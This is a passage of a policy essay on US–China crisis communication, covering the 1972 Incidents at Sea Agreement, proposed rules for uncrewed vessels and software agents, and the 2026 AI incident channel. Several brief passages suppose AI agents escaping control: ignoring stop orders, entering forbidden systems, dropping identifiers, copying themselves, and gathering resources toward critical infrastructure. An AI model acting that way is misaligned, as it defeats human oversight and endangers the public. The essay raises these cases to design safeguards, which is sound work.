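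### What would make an answer more likely

Proposals for better lines usually combine several remedies. How much each would help depends on why the calls fail.

| Remedy | If officers lack authority | If Beijing wants leverage | If Beijing thinks lines protect risky operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority delegated in advance | Removes the obstacle | Little help, since leaders can withdraw it | Little help |
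| Routine non-emergency use | Helps if staff practise on real incidents | Makes a suspension slightly more costly | Little help |
| Civilian hosts | No help without delegated authority | Some help | Helps if the line excludes military operations |
| Written messages that need no immediate reply | Lets an officer accept a message without answering it | The message still arrives | The message still arrives |

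Beijing is unlikely to give a duty officer full authority to discuss a crisis. But it might allow the officer to confirm that a message has arrived, pass it to named specialists and send back technical facts from an approved list. The officer could then do these things without having to guess whether a reply could end his career.

Ruhl hopes that regular use would build a shared habit of talking in a crisis, and Karson and Koh also recommend frequent exchanges. The defence link suggests that regular use may not be enough. Its staff often exchanged greetings and test calls but still could not handle anything sensitive. Exercises would be more useful if they resembled the real task. For example, each side could report a minor AI malfunction every few months and ask the other a technical question about it. Officials would then learn who has to approve an answer, and how long approval takes,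 before a real emergency.

Karson and Koh want civilian agencies to run an AI line because political quarrels disrupt military contacts especially easily. This is sensible, but civilian channels have failed too. China's foreign ministry kept Prueher waiting in 2001. In 2014, after the United States indicted Chinese hackers with alleged links to the military, China suspended its part in a joint working group on cybersecurity. This precedent should worry designers of an AI line, because a public accusation shut down the forum in which the two governments could have discussed it. A civilian line would have a better chance if neither side used it to make accusations. It would also be easier to defend in Beijing if it dealt with laboratory accidents and stolen models rather than American ships near the Chinese coast.

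Written messages look the most promising because Beijing's reasons for silence affect them least. A minister can decline a call but cannot easily avoid learning what a written message contains. Freeman and McFarland take up Ruhl's suggestion of a text line that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. If Clinton had been able to send such a message in 1999, Jiang could have read the American explanation on the first day while still refusing to speak, though he might not have believed it.

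A text line is much less useful to a government that needs information in return. In 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone, and its crew acknowledged radio messages asking for the drone's return but then ignored them. If a harmed government asked Beijing whether a Chinese laboratory had lost control of a model, Beijing could likewise acknowledge the question and not answer it.

It would be safer to have other ways of reaching Beijing as well. Freeman and McFarland recommend quiet, regular meetings like those the two governments held from the 1950s, when they did not recognise each other. They also recommend a non-partisan American coordinator who would stay in post when administrations change, and unofficial talks between retired officers and scholars. In 2020, contacts made through such talks passed the Chinese fears to the Pentagon before Milley made his call.

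### The memorandum announced in September 2026

After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The governments announced this commitment alongside the channel for AI incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. Relations between the militaries had already improved. In July a Pentagon official, Alvaro Smith, told guests at the Chinese embassy that communication was "stronger than it has been in years" (Robson, 2026).

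As of early December 2026, neither government had announced a signing. Officers from both sides met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed "additional channels" for managing crises, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). In mid-November the *South China Morning Post* reported, according to Церковный's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), that the negotiators hoped to finish before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, but that disagreements within the US administration were slowing them down. If the report is accurate, Washington was causing the delay this time, although Beijing usually had before.

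The presidents met on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention the memorandum. Global Times reported that Xi was still calling for governments to set up crisis communication mechanisms at a summit with Trump and the Russian president the same day. The two navies also held talks in Shanghai that week under their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, so the lack of a signature on the memorandum does not suggest a general breakdown in contact.

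Neither government has published a draft. Any memorandum they sign could improve relations between the two militaries. But unless it sets a deadline for acknowledging messages and lists the officials who may do so without asking their leaders first, a caller in a crisis would have little more assurance of an answer than Austin had in 2023.

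## Agreeing on conduct in advance: the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

Governments need fewer crisis calls if their forces have already agreed how to behave near each other. In the 1960s the American and Soviet navies had no such agreement, though they met all over the world. Pilots flew low over the other side's ships, crews aimed guns or searchlights at them, and captains steered at each other to see who would turn away first. In May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes of the American carrier USS *Essex*, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew. In the Sea of Japan, the destroyer USS *Walker* was trying to stop Soviet warships from disrupting a carrier's flights when they collided with it. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes both events as part of nearly a decade of such encounters.

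Each of them forced a captain to guess what the other side intended. A bomber flying straight at a carrier looks much the same whether its pilot is showing off or attacking.

The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to a short history by the Federation of American Scientists. The negotiators needed only two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to the naval staffs who ran the talks, treated them as a practical matter and kept them away from political attention. On 25 May 1972, the US Navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow during President Nixon's summit with Brezhnev.

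### What the two navies agreed

The agreement covers ships and aircraft on and over the high seas. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) sets out the agreement's main provisions.

| Subject | What the two sides must do |
|---|---|
| Ships near each other | Stay "well clear", keep out of the other side's formations, and not hinder ships that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies |
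| Surveillance ships | Keep far enough away to avoid a collision, and not embarrass or endanger the ship they are watching |
| Aircraft | Approach with great caution, perform no aerobatics over ships, drop nothing dangerous near them and show lights in the dark |
| Simulated attacks | Never aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side, launch objects towards its ships or light up their bridges |
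| Signals | Use the international code or signals agreed between them to show what a ship is doing, and warn when submarines are exercising nearby |
| Advance notice | Broadcast a warning, as a rule three to five days ahead, of any activity that could endanger ships or aircraft |
| Accidents | Send information about collisions and other incidents through the naval attachés, the naval officers posted to each embassy |
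| Review | Meet every year, or more often if both sides wish |

The ban on simulated attacks does the most to prevent mistaken blame. When mock attacks were routine, a threatened crew risked either ignoring a real attack or firing in response to a mock one. After both navies banned them, ships aimed guns at each other less often, crews had more reason to worry when it happened, and captains could cite a rule when they complained.

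The agreement sets no fixed distances. Soviet negotiators wanted a zone around each ship and aircraft that the other side could not enter, but the Americans refused. The two governments assigned a committee to study whether fixed distances could work. In 2018 an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute proposed them for aircraft because a captain may have to decide on self-defence before he can judge a pilot's intent. A fixed distance is easier to check than an instruction to stay "well clear", but a captain could exploit it by steering at a rival until the rival had to move.

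The agreement also has no outside judge. After a collision, each navy tells the other what it knows, and the two can go on disagreeing about whose fault it was.

At the committee's first meeting, officers on both sides who used the rules saw that extending them to civilian vessels would make them work better. On 22 May 1973, within a year of signing the agreement, the two sides signed a protocol in which each promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships.

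### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

Pedrozo writes that incidents dropped from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement taking effect. He takes the figures from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, and does not explain what counted as an incident. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary under President Reagan, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, but gave no figures.

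Totals like these depend on what crews choose to report. In the *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022), U.S. Navy headquarters acknowledged that commanders were underreporting incidents with Russia. It reminded them of a 15-day deadline and told them to report doubtful cases as violations, because gaps in the record weakened the American position at the yearly talks. A single deployment can also change the total. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that in April 1980 the United States accused Soviet forces of eight violations against one ship, the USS *Harlan County*. That is a fifth of the forty incidents that Pedrozo gives for a whole year.

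Even an accurate count would not show what caused the fall. The number of incidents depends on how often the two sides meet and how often a meeting goes wrong:

incidents = encounters × share of encounters that become incidents

The share of encounters that went wrong fell by 60 percent if the navies met as often in 1974 as in 1972, and by about 47 percent if they met a quarter less often. Nobody has published a count of encounters for those years, so the exact effect is unknown.

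Changes in deployment can reduce incidents without any agreement. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) notes that clashes between American and Soviet aircraft dropped steeply once American reconnaissance satellites were working, because pilots no longer had to fly so many dangerous missions to photograph Soviet bases. At sea, though, the Soviet navy was growing in the early 1970s. In October 1973, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean. According to Pedrozo, no serious incident occurred between them, which a shortage of encounters cannot explain.

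Détente, the improvement in relations between the superpowers in the 1970s, is a more plausible rival explanation, since the same summit produced both the naval agreement and the first limits on strategic nuclear weapons. Captains may have received orders to avoid confrontations. But the two navies avoided trouble even during the superpower crisis of October 1973. Détente was over by 1980, and Lehman still reported improvement in 1985.

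Better evidence comes from specific practices that changed after officers discussed them. In 1983 Lehman said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped". The Americans also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers because Soviet officers had complained. Lehman had an interest in praising his own navy's diplomacy, but the Reagan administration was not inclined to flatter Moscow. The agreement probably caused a good part of the drop in incidents from one hundred to forty, though those figures do not measure how much.

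The agreement could not stop a government that wanted a confrontation. In February 1988 two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped the American warships *Caron* and *Yorktown* off Crimea. To show that they did not need Moscow's permission, the Americans were sailing through waters that Moscow claimed, and neither side had misunderstood the other. The governments settled the matter in September 1989 by agreeing on what the law allowed. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Countering Russia at Sea* lists dangerous Russian manoeuvres from 2016 onwards, including interference with an American carrier group in the Mediterranean.

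Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, argues in the summary of a Wilson Center talk that the agreement did not ease tension and merely changed the form of confrontation. That may be true, but changing the form is enough to prevent mistaken blame, because hostile navies that avoid collisions and mock attacks give each other fewer reasons to think a war has started.

### Why the yearly meeting lasted

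Historians credit the agreement's long life mainly to direct contact between the navies. Incident reports go to naval attachés instead of diplomats, and most people at the yearly review are officers who know how ships behave. They can discuss a ship's dangerous turn as a matter of seamanship, and neither government has to make a public accusation.

The review came closest to collapse in 1980. After the invasion of Afghanistan, Pentagon officials considered postponing the meeting or moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna. Then, after the *Harlan County* incidents, a senior admiral recommended that the Pentagon approve a ninety-day delay if the head of the navy wanted one. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against it. He warned that the Soviet Union could call a postponement a breach and insist on renegotiating the whole agreement. He also pointed out that the review existed to let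 each side seek redress for violations, and the Americans now had violations to raise. His argument prevailed, and two weeks later the American delegation was in Moscow.

The Americans showed their displeasure over Afghanistan by cutting back the entertainment. In the Soviet Union, they refused lavish outings beyond Moscow, which annoyed their hosts, who kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Visiting Soviet officers had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia. Winkler nevertheless describes the talks of 1981, 1982 and 1983 as cordial.

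Prestige also gave Soviet admirals a reason of their own to keep the meetings going. The Soviet Union had traditionally been a land power, and Pedrozo notes that the agreement gave its navy a relationship with its American counterpart that the Soviet army did not have.

The annual review has been interrupted before. The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Talks on Avoiding Accidental Clashes* (2015) reported that the two navies met in June 2015 for the first time since the Ukraine crisis began. They resumed yearly meetings and held consultations in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). The message about underreporting went out in March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and was written on the assumption that there would be more talks to prepare for.

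Cifrino makes the most useful point for anyone designing a similar agreement. A meeting that the text requires every year is harder to withhold as a punishment than one that a side has to request, because if one side cancels it, the other may treat the whole agreement as void.

### The American and Chinese versions

The United States and China have no single equivalent of the 1972 agreement. They built up its parts separately over seventeen years.

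| Arrangement | What it provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 | Regular talks on safety at sea | Rules of conduct |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014 | Safe speeds and distances, standard phrases for radio contact, and steps to take if a ship breaks down; other Western Pacific navies also adopted it | Binding force, and any effect on encounters that one side has planned |
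| Memorandum on rules of behaviour, 2014, with an annex on air encounters, 2015 | Rules for American and Chinese ships and aircraft that meet | Agreement on where American forces may operate |

The 1998 agreement had its first serious test in 2001. A Chinese frigate ordered the American survey ship *Bowditch* out of the Yellow Sea in March, and the aircraft collision near Hainan followed a week later. The two sides did not discuss these events under the agreement until a special meeting in Guam in September. After Chinese vessels blocked the surveillance ship *Impeccable* in 2009, the Federation of American Scientists' *Incidents at Sea* judged the consultation mechanism plainly inadequate. The mechanism has also proved easier to suspend than the review with the Soviet Union. Its meetings were among those Beijing suspended in August 2022.

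The 2014 rules have had mixed results. American officials told reporters in 2015 that the rules had helped prevent a repeat of the worst encounters of 2013 and 2014, according to MarineLink. But a Chinese jet intercepted another American surveillance aircraft that September, and in 2018 a Chinese warship nearly hit the destroyer *Decatur*, as Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement* recounts. The Japan Times (2015) described the arrangements as mostly non-binding, full of exceptions and open to different readings by each side. UNCLOS Debate's *China and the U.S. should consider a new agreement* argues that encounters continue because most of them are planned and expected. American surveillance ships go near China deliberately, and Chinese ships go out to meet them. A code for chance meetings may make these encounters safer, but it will not reduce their number.

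### Would a US–China copy be a mistake?

Several American admirals and scholars have called for the United States and China to adopt a full copy of the 1972 agreement. Pedrozo, who advised the Pentagon while the 1998 agreement was being negotiated, thinks this would be a mistake. Some of his reasons are now outdated. He wrote that a copy would flatter a Chinese navy with no global reach and no aircraft carriers, but China has since put three carriers into service. He also expected a Cold War instrument to turn a country that Washington hoped to befriend into an adversary, but few people in either capital would worry about that now.

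Pedrozo's other objections are harder to dismiss. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted their warships to sail freely, whereas China claims a right to restrict foreign military activity in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. Pedrozo expects Chinese negotiators to demand fixed distances and then use them to push American surveillance away from the coast altogether. He adds that a navy-to-navy agreement would not have covered the cargo ships and fishing boats that harassed American vessels in 2009, even though some of them acted on the directions of Chinese government ships. He also considers new rules unnecessary because the international collision regulations already cover how ships should avoid a crash.

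A study from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University finds that China harasses US surveillance ships to make their operations riskier and more costly, so that Washington will reduce them. If the danger is deliberate, China would defeat its own purpose by promising to remove it.

According to the same study, however, the US military had faced this problem with the Soviet Union, and the two eventually found a protocol that benefited both. Soviet captains had also harassed American ships on purpose. A similar agreement with China would therefore be possible, but it would probably add little because most of its provisions already exist, a 2023 U.S. Naval Institute article concluded. Washington and Beijing lack a review that neither side cancels and rules that cover the civilian boats. The lack of rules for civilians matters especially for AI because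 companies run most of the advanced systems.

### A proposal for autonomous systems

Horowitz and Scharre set out their "international autonomous incidents agreement" in a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Besides the doubt about human intent, they worry that commanders may be unable to recall an autonomous ship or aircraft that has lost its radio link.

Their precedents include maritime prize law as well as the 1972 agreement. From the Middle Ages to the nineteenth century, prize law governed how warships and licensed private raiders could treat other vessels in wartime. A captain months from home was, in effect, an autonomous system, so states set rules in advance for whom he could attack, how he had to identify himself and how he had to treat a captured crew.

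Other countries can check whether a drone follows a rule about behaviour by watching what it does, but an inspector cannot see its level of autonomy the way he can count its missiles. To support such rules, Horowitz and Scharre suggest that states could mark their autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals, keep them out of some areas, share information before deploying them in disputed places, and hold military talks about incidents.

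The best rules would be self-enforcing, meaning that a state would hurt itself by breaking them. For example, each side could announce that its drones never shoot first but always return fire, which would give the other side a reason not to shoot. Rules are weaker when obeying them puts a state at a disadvantage. Submarines in the First World War could follow prize law only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and their commanders soon stopped following it.

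The idea has since gained supporters, but no states have signed such an agreement. Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, had already recommended measures of this kind in February 2020, citing the 1972 agreement. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant for a feasibility study and a workshop where one participant thought that more hours had been spent on the subject that day than on all previous days combined. Tom Shugart, in a CNAS (2024) report, proposed measures for uncrewed ships and aircraft in the Indo-Pacific and suggested that like-minded states could start without China. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, revived the proposal as a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning, perhaps built on the existing US–China maritime talks. Godek and Elmgren, in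 *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, apply the structure of the 1998 agreement to AI incidents in general.

### What a rule could say about an uncrewed vessel

The 1972 rules need fairly small changes for a ship with nobody on board. A draft might read:

- An uncrewed vessel shows an agreed pattern of lights and broadcasts a registration number, the state that operates it and whether it is in contact with its operator.
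- It stays at least 500 metres from the other side's ships and keeps its weapons stowed.
- If it loses contact for more than ten minutes, it slows down, broadcasts that fact and heads for a point that its operator has notified in advance.
- The operating state names an officer who is on duty whenever the vessel is at sea, and it answers for the vessel's movements whether or not anyone ordered them.

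The numbers are only illustrations, but a draft needs some because a programmer has to enter a figure. Human captains can work with "well clear" because they share training in seamanship. Negotiators could meet Pedrozo's objection by measuring the distance from ships and never from a coast, so that accepting it would concede nothing about who controls the water.

The signal should describe what the vessel will do rather than how autonomous it is. A message such as "out of contact and returning to base" is hard to misunderstand. Horowitz and Scharre warn that degrees of autonomy are unclear, that operators have misunderstood their own machines, and that outsiders who trust a signal but misread it may be no safer than if they had no signal.

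Under the last clause, a state accepts that it must deal with the consequences of a vessel's behaviour, but not that it intended them. A government is more likely to admit that a drone is its own if it can do so without admitting to an attack.

### What a rule could say about a software agent

Software agents need a different model, and the 1989 Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities between the United States and the Soviet Union provides part of one. It dealt with interference in the networks that commanders use to control their forces. As Raynova summarises it, a side that detects harmful interference may inform the other. If the other side finds that its own activities are the cause, it must act quickly to end them. Article II, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series (1990), also obliges both sides to resolve any resulting incident peacefully.

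The procedure suits an AI incident because it can begin before anyone has proved intent or even identified who is responsible. The interference must stop, but informing the other side is optional, which is sensible because a government may not want to reveal what its sensors can detect.

An AI version would need a contact at each large developer and cloud company who is reachable at any hour and has the authority to shut down an agent or cancel its passwords. If the rule had applied in July 2026, Hugging Face could have sent the intruder's account names and server addresses to all these contacts on 16 July, and each company would have had to search its records. OpenAI's staff would have known what to look for three days before their monitoring tool raised an alert.

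The counterpart to the 1972 signals is an identifier, a tag that an agent attaches to its requests and that the receiving computer can check against a register of operators. This would help with honest mistakes, such as when an agent floods a hospital's website while following legitimate instructions. It would have helped less in the Hugging Face incident, where the agents relayed their traffic through an outside account that would probably have carried no tag. Investigators would have to judge how much weight to give an identifier as evidence.

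Some systems should be off limits to all agents without the owner's permission. The 1989 agreement let the two sides designate "special caution areas", where their forces had to stay in contact and take extra care. For software, such areas could include hospital networks, the controls of power stations and dams, and the systems that warn of nuclear attack. Negotiators should list types of system rather than addresses, because a list of addresses would help attackers. They will find it easier to agree on hospitals than on military networks, where each side's spies are already at work.

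Advance notice would also work for AI. A developer planning a test like OpenAI's could tell its government's contact point a few days ahead when the test will run and which accounts it will use. If something escaped, officials would at least know which developer to ask first.

### Where the comparison with ships fails

Because ships are large, few and flagged, each navy in 1972 could see most encounters for itself and usually knew whose vessel it had met. AI agents are visible only through the records they leave, one operator can run thousands at once, and a victim may not learn of an encounter for days. Horowitz and Scharre argue for rules about behaviour mainly because outsiders can observe it, but this holds only weakly for a program inside a network, compared with a drone at sea. A warning about an agent would therefore have to go to every operator, whereas a captain could signal the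 ship in front of him.

The parties would also differ. Warner and Gorshkov could give orders to every ship their agreement covered. A government that signs an AI agreement must first bind its companies by law or licence, and even then it cannot control a criminal running an open-weight model. The rules could miss many of the actors who cause trouble, as with China's fishing boats.

Governments would have reasons to cheat. Horowitz and Scharre doubt that the United States, China and Russia share clear interests in how states behave in cyberspace, where all three spy. An agency that uses an agent to break into a foreign ministry will not attach an identifier to it, so an intruder without one could be working for a spy agency or a criminal, or acting outside anyone's control. An agreement is more likely to succeed if it covers only events that every signatory wants to avoid, such as an accident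 in a power grid.

When a crew loses control of a ship's steering, it can still hoist a signal, drop anchor or radio for help. But when an operator loses control of an AI agent, the agent may drop its identifier, enter forbidden systems and ignore an order to stop, and it may do so because following the rules would keep it from completing its task. The obligations therefore have to fall on people and on equipment that the agent does not control. A cloud company can cut off the agent's server whatever the agent is trying to do, provided that someone has told the company which server it is. This will not be enough if the agent has copied itself to machines elsewhere.

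A yearly review would also be too slow. Naval officers who met in 1973 were discussing much the same ships as in 1972, but an AI developer may replace its leading model several times between annual meetings. The 1972 text allowed more frequent consultations, and the parties to an AI agreement would probably need them every two or three months, with engineers from the companies present.

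## Setting up the US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China took almost three years just to agree that they should have a channel for AI incidents, whereas the American and Soviet navies settled their rules in two sessions of nine days. The two governments have published very little about how the AI channel will work.

### From Woodside to New York, 2023–2026

The idea of such a channel predates the diplomacy. In January 2023, OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, hosted a workshop that Shoker and colleagues later wrote up. Participants discussed six confidence-building measures: crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published documentation for models, ways of marking AI-generated content, joint testing and exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations.

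The two governments took up AI risk that November, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California. Ruhl recounts that Biden promised to convene experts and told Xi they had to understand each other "with no misconceptions or miscommunications".

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and made little headway. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, attributes this to a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. This is an American account of a closed meeting, and the mismatch may also have reflected China's priorities, since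 a government that mainly wanted to complain about export controls would have sent officials who could do that.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander, who consider the announcement a good model for later understandings on AI, note that the two governments negotiated only its timing and setting. It was a modest step, because it gave officials no procedure to follow in a crisis.

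Interest revived in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and would not be released to the public. Anthropic's programme to help other organisations protect their systems grew to 150 members in 15 countries, but none of the members was Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model. According to Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, Mythos worried Chinese specialists and pushed the Trump administration towards closer oversight of advanced models.

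President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the meeting made the two countries' handling of AI more pragmatic. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the governments would draw up a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and that talks would probably start within four to eight weeks. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue about AI.

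The talks started four months later, as an item on a trade agenda. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. The state media report in China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers AI in a single sentence at the end. Four days later, according to the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. That description excludes the earlier Geneva talks, which were held outside those consultations.

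Bessent said that the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. But *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that, that same week, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his summit with Xi in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is". The summit closed on 25 September without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

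### The two texts of September

The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit late that evening. Beijing published its own version on 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the passages on AI from both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
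| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of them |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | The two countries agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | The two countries agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

Both governments called the November meeting the "next" exchange, so they evidently count the New York conversation as the first. Both also described the channel as one they had yet to establish. Neither government's text includes the limit to incidents affecting national security that Bessent had mentioned days earlier.

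The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Beijing has not adopted the term in its own statements. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the leaders' next meeting, Trump uses the term, but Xi says "artificial intelligence".

This difference is probably harmless in a summit statement, because the administration uses SI to mean AI in general. It could cause trouble in operating instructions. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official could decide that a break-in by an ordinary agent was not an "SI incident" and did not belong in the channel. The instructions should define the systems they cover once, in both languages, and state that the two names mean the same thing.

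The Chinese statement was a single page, and ABC News described it as light on details. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, still saw some significance in the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management. He took it as an effort to make the relationship's stability depend less on the two leaders.

### What happened in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public account so far of what Washington wants. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also confirmed they had agreed on a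 direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump listed SI with farm products and energy as areas for closer cooperation. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that he also warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Xinhua's Chinese account does not mention the incident channel.

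It does not mention a military understanding either, although Bessent announced one on American television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions he gave: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and nobody should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". The first would cover a drone's choice of target, whereas one general's approval of a whole campaign might satisfy the last. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

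If the understanding holds, it goes well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But it could also make mistaken blame more likely, because once both governments have declared that a human takes part in every military decision, each will tend to assume that a human chose any harmful act by the other's military AI. A state whose drone had malfunctioned would then need a quick and credible way to explain that no one had chosen the act.

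Public reports up to late November mention no separate session of the AI dialogue that month. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Several basic facts about the channel also remain unpublished. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed to the first three of these gaps:

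- who would staff the channel
- which incidents call for an alert
- what happens after one side sends an alert
- whether the channel is working yet, and whether anyone has tested it
- how it relates to the planned memorandum on military crisis communication.

Officials may have settled some of these points in private, but anyone designing a similar channel has to work through them without knowing what Washington and Beijing decided.

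### Who should host it

In 2024, Ruhl proposed one line covering civilian and military AI, or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing lines. He gave two scenarios. In the first, an American autonomous system in the South China Sea malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese military that whatever the system is doing is unintended. In the second, China learns that a leading civilian laboratory in a third country has trained a highly advanced AI that has begun to behave strangely, gathering resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. The two governments may have only minutes to act together.

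The channel needs a different host for each of these scenarios. In the first, the message has to reach an officer who can tell nearby ships to hold their fire. In the second, it has to reach someone who can call stock exchanges and cloud companies, which few naval commands could do quickly.

Elmgren and Koh, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), chose civilian hosts because military contacts are easily disrupted. In a separate IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren would have a coordinating group oversee military and non-military subgroups, and would leave military AI "in the physical world" to the existing defence channels. This division fits Ruhl's scenarios better, but someone still has to sort the messages, because officials whose ports have just stopped working will not know whether a military system is responsible. Each desk would therefore need standing orders to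 pass on messages meant for the other.

Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department for the American end of the channel, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is the government's main point of contact with the leading AI developers and has agreements to evaluate their models before release, so its staff should know whom to call. The State Department already hosts the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has a diplomat as director and a senior military officer as deputy. An AI centre could copy this arrangement, with a deputy from CAISI.

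The natural counterpart in Beijing is the foreign ministry. The head of its arms control department, Sun Xiaobo, also coordinates its work on AI and has co-chaired a dialogue on the subject with Britain. Because the ministry lacks technical expertise, Elmgren and Koh would pair it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator, or put the regulator in charge. They expect the regulator to be able to send a warning to specialists without first referring it to political leaders. That seems optimistic. The Cyberspace Administration is a Party organ as well as a state body, and its closeness to the leadership could speed up a decision from above but gives a duty officer no obvious reason to act without one.

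So far the two governments have handled AI through the officials who negotiate tariffs, which none of these proposals recommends. One advantage is that the officials know each other, since the September talks were the eighth round of these consultations. Another is that both Bessent and He have access to their presidents. But the same officials bargain over chips and farm goods, so during a trade dispute either side could easily suspend an AI channel they ran. MacCarthy and Schonander want the AI talks kept apart from export controls. The governments could reduce the danger by keeping the dialogue with the trade negotiators and giving the duty desk to agencies that take no part in the bargaining.

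### Voluntary or binding

Ruhl modelled his "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" on the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, which also covered warnings of planned missile launches. Similarly, each country would notify the other of major AI training runs or new military systems that use AI. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would go further and seek agreements that constrain what both countries develop.

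Elmgren and Koh want a channel that imposes no enforceable commitments. They prefer the word "notification" to "reporting" because "reporting" suggests regulation. MacCarthy and Schonander also reject bargaining. They borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment the idea of "parallel" action, in which each government adopts a safeguard because it thinks the safeguard is sensible, whether or not the other does the same.

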